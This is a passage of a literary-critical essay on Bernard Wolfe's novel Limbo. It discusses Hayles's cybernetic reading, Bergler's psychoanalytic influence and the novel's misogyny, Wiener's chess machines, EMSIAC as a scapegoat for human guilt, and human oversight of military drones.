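Hayles bases her interpretation on the difference between a hyphen, which joins two opposites without changing either, and a splice, which joins them into one circuit, so that a change anywhere in it changes both, including the mind. She argues that Wolfe wanted human and machine to be hyphenated but wrote a story in which they are spliced. The pro-pros defend their artificial limbs by pointing out that they can be removed. But the sockets stay in the body, and a whole economy and system of rank have grown up around amputation, so nobody can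 go back to the way things were. During the war Martine escaped EMSIAC by ripping out its cables, but he can't do the same in 1990 because the weapons are now parts of people.

The details she cites support much of this. The sockets are permanent, the limbs respond to their wearers' nerves, and the quarrel over columbium shows that the Inland Strip and the East Union can no longer do without the limbs. Immob's followers are wrong to think of them as equipment they have acquired.

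The claim about minds is harder to support. If the pros change how people think, Wolfe's soldiers of 1990 ought to think differently from those of 1972, but they seem much the same. They are proud, suspicious and obedient, and their leaders want what leaders wanted before. Martine's main complaint about Immob is that it altered bodies but left the impulse behind war untouched, and the plot supports him. On this point the story fits the hyphen better than the splice.

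Martine's hyphen also joins its two terms more tightly than Hayles allows. He adopted it because he couldn't remove aggression without losing eroticism, and two traits that can't survive separately are already close to what she calls a splice. Martine applies the idea to pairs of drives within one person, and the extension to people and machines is mostly Hayles's. She may be right that Wolfe would have resisted a true merger of people and machines, but Martine's theory of human nature isn't evidence that he would have.

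She then applies the same pattern to the book itself. She treats Wolfe's drawings and the lines that trail down some of his pages as attachments to the text, as pros are attachments to a trunk, and puns on "prose" and "pros". This reading is ingenious and describes an unusual feature of the printed novel, but it is weak evidence about cybernetics because an illustrated page doesn't measure or correct anything.

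### Bergler's share, and the women

Wolfe uses cybernetics to explain how the artificial limbs work, but he draws on the ideas of his psychoanalyst, Bergler, to explain why millions of men would volunteer to lose their own. Ryder says that Bergler's theory of psychic masochism dominates the novel so completely that modern readers find it hard to look past. The SF Encyclopedia also says Wolfe based the book on his knowledge of psychoanalysis, especially his understanding of masochism.

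Hayles describes the theory Wolfe adapted from Bergler's work on narcissism, in which a baby boy is outraged to discover that his mother is separate from him and that his body doesn't extend over the whole world. Freud had traced the boy's fear of castration to his first sight of female genitals, but Bergler placed the crucial injury earlier, in the separation from the mother. On this theory, a man who has his limbs removed is trying to become a baby again, with attentive women to meet his needs. Wolfe makes the point by putting the anti-pros in baby baskets.

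The plot depends more on Bergler's idea of masochism than on Wiener's cybernetics. Nobody would join Immob without masochism, so there would be no story. The joke in the notebook also depends on it, as does Martine's final belief that self-knowledge must do what surgery can't. Wolfe could still have written about a peace movement of amputees that ends in war if he had left out the artificial limbs, though he would have needed another way to start the shooting. Wiener supplies the machinery and much of the novel's language about nerves and control.

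The two influences were easier to combine than they may look. In the chapter of *Cybernetics* that attacks lobotomy, Wiener says that surgery and shock treatment act mainly on worries circulating at the time, and that long-term memories need psychoanalysis or something like it. The analyst uncovers hidden memories and makes them less harmful by helping the patient accept them. Wiener calls this "perfectly consistent" with his book. A reader could therefore reject lobotomy and choose psychoanalysis while still agreeing with Wiener, as Martine more or less does.

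Wolfe also took a theory of women from Bergler, and the novel is misogynistic throughout. Bergler held that the only normal orgasm for a woman is a vaginal one, with the man on top. Martine agrees, and he finds it obscene that under Immob women take the lead in sex while limbless men lie still. He calls every woman he has slept with frigid, except his island wife, and never considers that the trouble might be his. When he rapes Neen, he is also enforcing Bergler's rule. The narrator insists that women provoke men's violence against them, including rape. Hayles attributes these opinions to Wolfe as well as to Martine.

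Hayles applies her argument about the splice to the sexes. Wolfe wants men and women to be opposites, with men active and women passive, but his story keeps making each depend on the other. A man wearing pros (artificial limbs) is a superman, but when he takes them off for sex he is as helpless as an infant. Immob forbids women to have artificial limbs, yet one of Wolfe's drawings shows a naked woman with three of them growing from each nipple, holding a huge hypodermic needle beside a limbless man in a nappy. Hayles identifies her as Rosemary, the nurse whom Helder raped, because the name comes up just before the picture. She concludes that male and female, like man and machine, form a feedback circuit.

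"Feedback" has become a loose metaphor by this point, since nobody is using a measured result to correct their next action. Murphy, in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of Hayles's book, finds the chapter thorough but thinks it loses focus about halfway through, when Hayles turns to gender, as if she had merged two essays. Hayles's evidence about the misogyny still stands without the circuit. It also shows that the misogyny can't be dismissed as a blemish on a novel about machines, because Wolfe builds it into his explanation of war. If men maim themselves because their mothers once withdrew from them, the blame for Immob and the wars before it ultimately falls on women.

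## Who is to blame when a machine runs the war?

### From chess to strategy

Martine explains in his wartime notebook where EMSIAC came from. In the passages that Ryder quotes and summarizes, "games specialists" turn ENIAC into a chess champion, and the next step is military strategy, a problem "licked by the mid-sixties". The chess part of this history has a basis in fact, since mathematicians, including Wiener, were already discussing chess machines in the late 1940s.

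The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Under the theory, a player in a game such as chess should choose each move on the assumption that the opponent will make the best possible reply. Wiener added a note to *Cybernetics* on whether a machine could play chess this way. He thought that perfect play was beyond any machine or person, and that a machine that only obeyed the rules would be little harder to build than a railway's interlocking signals. He proposed a machine between these extremes, which would work through every legal move and reply for two or three moves ahead and score the resulting positions. Checkmating the opponent would score highest and being checkmated lowest, with captures and checks in between.

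Suppose the machine has two possible moves, with scores invented for illustration. The opponent's replies to the first lead to positions worth 9 or −5 to the machine, and replies to the second lead to positions worth 3 or 2. The machine scores each move by the worst reply, which gives −5 and 2, so it plays the second. It passes up the chance of 9 because a good opponent would never allow it. Wiener expected such a machine to beat careless players, lose to skilled ones, and play about as well as most people. He did not mention war in the note.

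In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described a chess machine designed by Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories. It would score control of the board and the protection of pieces, among other things, and would look a move or two further ahead when the position was unsettled. Looking much further was hopeless because, if each player had 30 legal moves at every turn, two moves by each side would give 810,000 sequences and three would give 729 million. Wiener still accepted that the machine might play like a strong amateur or even a master. Shannon had suggested that it could be the first step towards a machine that would evaluate military situations and find the best move. Wiener told his readers that Shannon was "not talking moonshine" and that the danger was imminent, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory had made a deep impression in Washington.

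In "Self Portrait", a drunken Ellsom recounts this history and garbles the two theorists' names as "Von Morgan and Neumanstern". He recalls that Wiener announced a chess machine was feasible, and that Shannon said Wiener "wasn't just talking" and set out to build one. The rest is fiction. In 1955 the machine beats the world champion, Fortunescu, in every game for four hours while officers from Washington look on. Ellsom begins to feel afraid and gets drunk that night. The General Staff thinks of war as chess with the world's population for pawns, and orders a machine to direct it. Ellsom says, "Wiener warned this might happen, and he was right."

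Wiener's remarks on Shannon appear in the 1954 text, but Wolfe can only have read the 1950 one. Some of the chapter was certainly written later, since Wiener refers in it to "the developments of the 1950s". But the warning was probably already in the first edition, because in Ellsom's speech, written by November 1951, Wolfe credits Wiener with a warning that is not in the chess note in *Cybernetics*. A phrase in *Limbo* also suggests this. Wolfe writes that each EMSIAC needs an opponent with "similar statistical preferences and revulsions". In his pages on chess, Wiener distinguishes a machine's "statistical preference" for some kinds of behaviour from the constraints that its builders make unalterable. The similarity could be a coincidence, but in both books the phrase appears in a discussion of machines that play chess.

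### Why one EMSIAC stops when the other does

Each side in Wolfe's war has one EMSIAC, which sends orders from a single place to all its units on ticker tape. Even the plane that Martine steals carries a printer. Ellsom says the machine planned in the story would take in reports from every front and revise its strategy from moment to moment. This is feedback on the scale of a world war, with soldiers carrying out the machine's orders.

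The war stops when one EMSIAC goes out of action, because neither machine can run without the other. In the passage Ryder quotes, Wolfe calls each one "a chess player and nothing but a chess player". It could cope with any situation as long as it had an opponent, but "it was built to play a two-handed game, not solitaire".

Ryder objects that this makes no sense. The object of a war is to win, and wars are not chess games between equal forces on an even board. If one EMSIAC is gone, the side that depended on it is crippled, so the other side should take the victory. He suggests that Wolfe may have left the flaw in on purpose. Wolfe gives the computer war relatively little attention but very clearly criticizes people who obey without question, and a war that ends absurdly suits a satire on them.

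Wiener's chess note gives Wolfe a partial defence that Ryder doesn't consider. The machine in the note scores each move by the opponent's most damaging reply. Without an opponent there are no replies, so a machine built exactly that way would have no basis for choosing. But the same method gives checkmate the highest score of all. If EMSIAC's builders had entered the loss of the enemy's command as checkmate, the surviving machine would have registered a win. Wolfe's plot requires builders who never thought of this, and commanders on the surviving side who can't see that they have won. This is hard to believe as engineering, but Wolfe is satirizing people who stop thinking when the printer stops, so Ryder's second thought is probably right.

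Ryder also asks why neither machine foresaw its end or protected itself, and says it is almost as if both wanted to die, like their masochistic makers. A simpler explanation is that nobody had instructed them to protect themselves. Wiener described a different weakness in 1961, too late for Wolfe, when he added a chapter to *Cybernetics*. He writes that a player who always assumes a perfect opponent will be too cautious for war. Napoleon beat the Austrians in Italy partly because he knew they were too set in their ways to exploit the new methods of war.

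Wolfe had tried a tidier ending in "Self Portrait". Ellsom's friend Lundy imagines two hostile countries asking their machines to calculate the date on which war should begin. On that day, each country holds a ceremony with speeches and choral singing, and then its leading cyberneticists drop the country's whole nuclear arsenal on its own machine. Everyone then goes home to build another machine and more bombs for the next "Mushroom Day". Parks objects that one country might hide a second machine and a second set of bombs. Ellsom calls him a Boy Scout, but this time Parks is right. In *Limbo*, Vishinu and Helder both use the ceremonies of the Olympic Games as cover while they prepare for war.

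### Wiener on handing over a decision

Wiener had faced the question of responsibility before he published either book. A research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. He refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947. Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He wrote that guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would protect nobody at home. He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was a formal protest, but it let him raise the issue in public. He added that he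 did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

The letter had admirers on the Trotskyist left, where Wolfe had once worked. The columnist Fenwick (1947) quoted it that March and praised its "moral firmness rare in these times". Nothing shows that Wolfe read the column or the letter. Hayles observes that Wiener's stand did not keep cybernetics out of war, and that he had helped to link the two.

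*The Human Use of Human Beings* extends the question from weapons to decisions. Wiener quotes at length from a review of *Cybernetics* that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, published in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect facts about production, markets and average human psychology, predict how a situation would probably develop, and find the most favourable decision. As evidence that such prediction was possible in principle, he cited the apparatus for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Wiener had worked on this aiming problem during the war. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle thought the forecasts would remain stable only if the masses were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit,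 or if people willingly referred their decisions to a few privileged players.

Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to seize power. He feared that some group would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods so narrow and indifferent to people that a machine might have devised them. He thought the second danger had already arrived. In both the United States and the Soviet Union, he wrote, a kind of governing machine was operating, although it consisted of a technique and a "machine-like group of men" instead of a single computer.

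He then divides decision-making machines into those that learn and those that do not. A machine that cannot learn is "completely literal-minded" and carries out its instructions whether or not they express what its owner wanted. Wiener compares it with the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death in an accident. A machine that learns is more like the genie in the bottle, because it need not decide as its owner would have. Wiener says nobody should let either kind of machine decide their conduct without first examining the laws by which it acts. He warns that anyone who throws the responsibility onto the machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

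Wiener was using these stories before 1950. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) prints excerpts from an essay that Wiener wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949 but that the paper never published. In it, Wiener uses both the monkey's paw and the genie, and says that machines will do what people ask even when those people should have asked for something else. Wolfe could not have seen the unpublished essay. But since Wiener already had the stories, and Dubarle's review was also out by then, he probably included all of this material in the first edition, though the wording may have differed.

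Wiener closes the chapter by warning that when an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood, because whatever serves as part of a machine is part of it. He says that handing a decision to a bureau, a vast laboratory, an army or a corporation is as dangerous as handing it to a computer.

### EMSIAC as an alibi

In his notebook, Martine calls EMSIAC the mechanical brain that has "robbed" man of his decisions and "made" him a slave. He puts both verbs in inverted commas because he doesn't believe the machine did either. People invented EMSIAC, he writes, "in order that man could go on feeling sorry for himself". Ryder bases his interpretation on this passage. He argues that people designed the two machines, that soldiers chose to carry out the printed orders, and that the survivors then blamed the machines, which relieved them of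 their share of the guilt.

Looking back, Martine decides that everyone he had known, himself included, had been "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains". The big EMSIAC had only pooled their little wars into a large one. He counts his life with Irene, the wife he left in America, among the little wars. While operating on the maimed pilot Babyface, he reflects that a man in such pain needs a living thing to blame, and that for the moment he will be Babyface's "personal EMSIAC".

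Ryder uses René Girard's theory of sacrifice to explain why people blame EMSIAC. In that theory, a community turns its violence on a substitute victim to protect its own members. The victim has to resemble the community closely enough to carry its guilt, so people must first treat EMSIAC as something like a person. But if it is enough like a person to be guilty, it is no guiltier than anyone else who took part. Girard adds that the people performing the sacrifice must not understand what they are doing, and in Ryder's reading only Martine does.

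Martine's desertion, which he credits to "my unrobotized side," is practical proof that people could refuse EMSIAC. If one man can rip out the printer and fly away, the machine ruled only because the others did what it printed. It is limited proof, though, because Martine had a plane within reach and a doctor's freedom to think, and even he had obeyed for years. Soldiers who disobey risk a court martial or death, as Ryder says of real armies. Obeying under such a threat is still a choice, but it deserves less blame than designing the machine or giving it command. Martine overlooks this difference when he speaks of little EMSIACs.

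Wiener and Wolfe agree that the machine is not to blame and that a person can become part of one. They disagree about why people give their decisions away. Wiener's American has plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what": he knows how to get things done but has not thought about which things are worth doing. He accepts the machine's decision because it is skilful and he is incurious, and the result horrifies him. Wolfe's characters get what they want, which is to suffer and to have something else to blame for it. The loss of control that Wiener treats as an unwanted result of delegation is, in Martine's view, its purpose. Wiener's remedy of examining the machine before trusting it would do little for people who built it as an excuse.

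Wiener also refused more openly than Martine did. He turned down one request in a signed letter, which he shared with other scientists so that they could decide for themselves. Martine left in secret, and the only account of his reasons was a notebook full of jokes he left for Helder to find.

### Helder and the literal-minded machine

Helder follows Martine's notebook literally, as Wiener's machine follows an instruction. Martine had written that people might as well volunteer for their wounds, and Helder organized the volunteering. Ryder notes that Helder took the words literally and missed the inverted commas around "robbed" and "made", but he never cites Wiener. The comparison with Wiener's machine is an inference from Wolfe's and Wiener's texts, and no evidence shows that Wolfe intended it.

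The comparison between Helder and Wiener's literal-minded machine works well up to a point. In *The Monkey's Paw* the father gets his money in a form he would never have accepted, and Martine gets a pacifist movement in the same way. Under Wiener's rule, if a literal-minded machine does harm, the fault lies with whoever gave it the instruction without thinking about how it might carry it out. By that standard Martine must answer for his joke, and the M on the athletes' clothes is there to remind him. But Martine never gave Helder an instruction, and a human reader, unlike a machine that cannot learn, can be expected to recognize a joke. Helder is also not consistently literal. He preached disarmament while stockpiling weapons, which no faithful reading of the notebook required. When the bombs fall, Martine thinks that "Helder had become EMSIAC". By then Helder is closer to the leaders Wiener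 feared, who use a mechanical system to control other people, than to a literal-minded machine.

### A human in the loop

Ryder applies the scapegoat argument to armed drones. Military commanders promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person oversees the machine and takes responsibility for what it does. According to Ryder, computers already do most of the flying, target selection and missile guidance, while the operators follow procedures almost as rigid as the software. He cites the philosopher Laurie Calhoun, who points out that killing is the operators' business and that the agencies behind them become dispensable if they don't do it. An operator therefore has many reasons to approve the machine's choices and few to reject them. Ryder thinks the operators' main use may be to take the blame when something goes wrong, whereas in *Limbo* people use a machine to escape blame.

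Ryder finds the same contradiction in the treatment of ordinary soldiers. Armies train them to obey automatically, but courts expect them to refuse unlawful orders. His example is Alexander Blackman, a British marine who shot a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan in 2011. A court found Blackman guilty of murder in 2013, partly on footage from another marine's helmet camera, but the conviction was later reduced to manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility. Ryder says we can find soldiers guilty "for behaving exactly as programmed". Blackman is a poor example of that, because by Ryder's own account Blackman's superiors would have preferred him to act more like a robot.

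In the end Ryder doubts that any decision is distinctively human. A soldier who spares an exposed enemy may only be showing that his training has failed, and the enemy may kill someone later. If Ryder is right, he undercuts the argument he takes from Wolfe, because the soldiers of the Third World War can be blamed for obeying EMSIAC only if they were able to refuse. His case about drones requires only that operators lack the time, information or authority to overrule the machine. He shows that they have incentives to agree with it, but gives no figures on how often they refuse.
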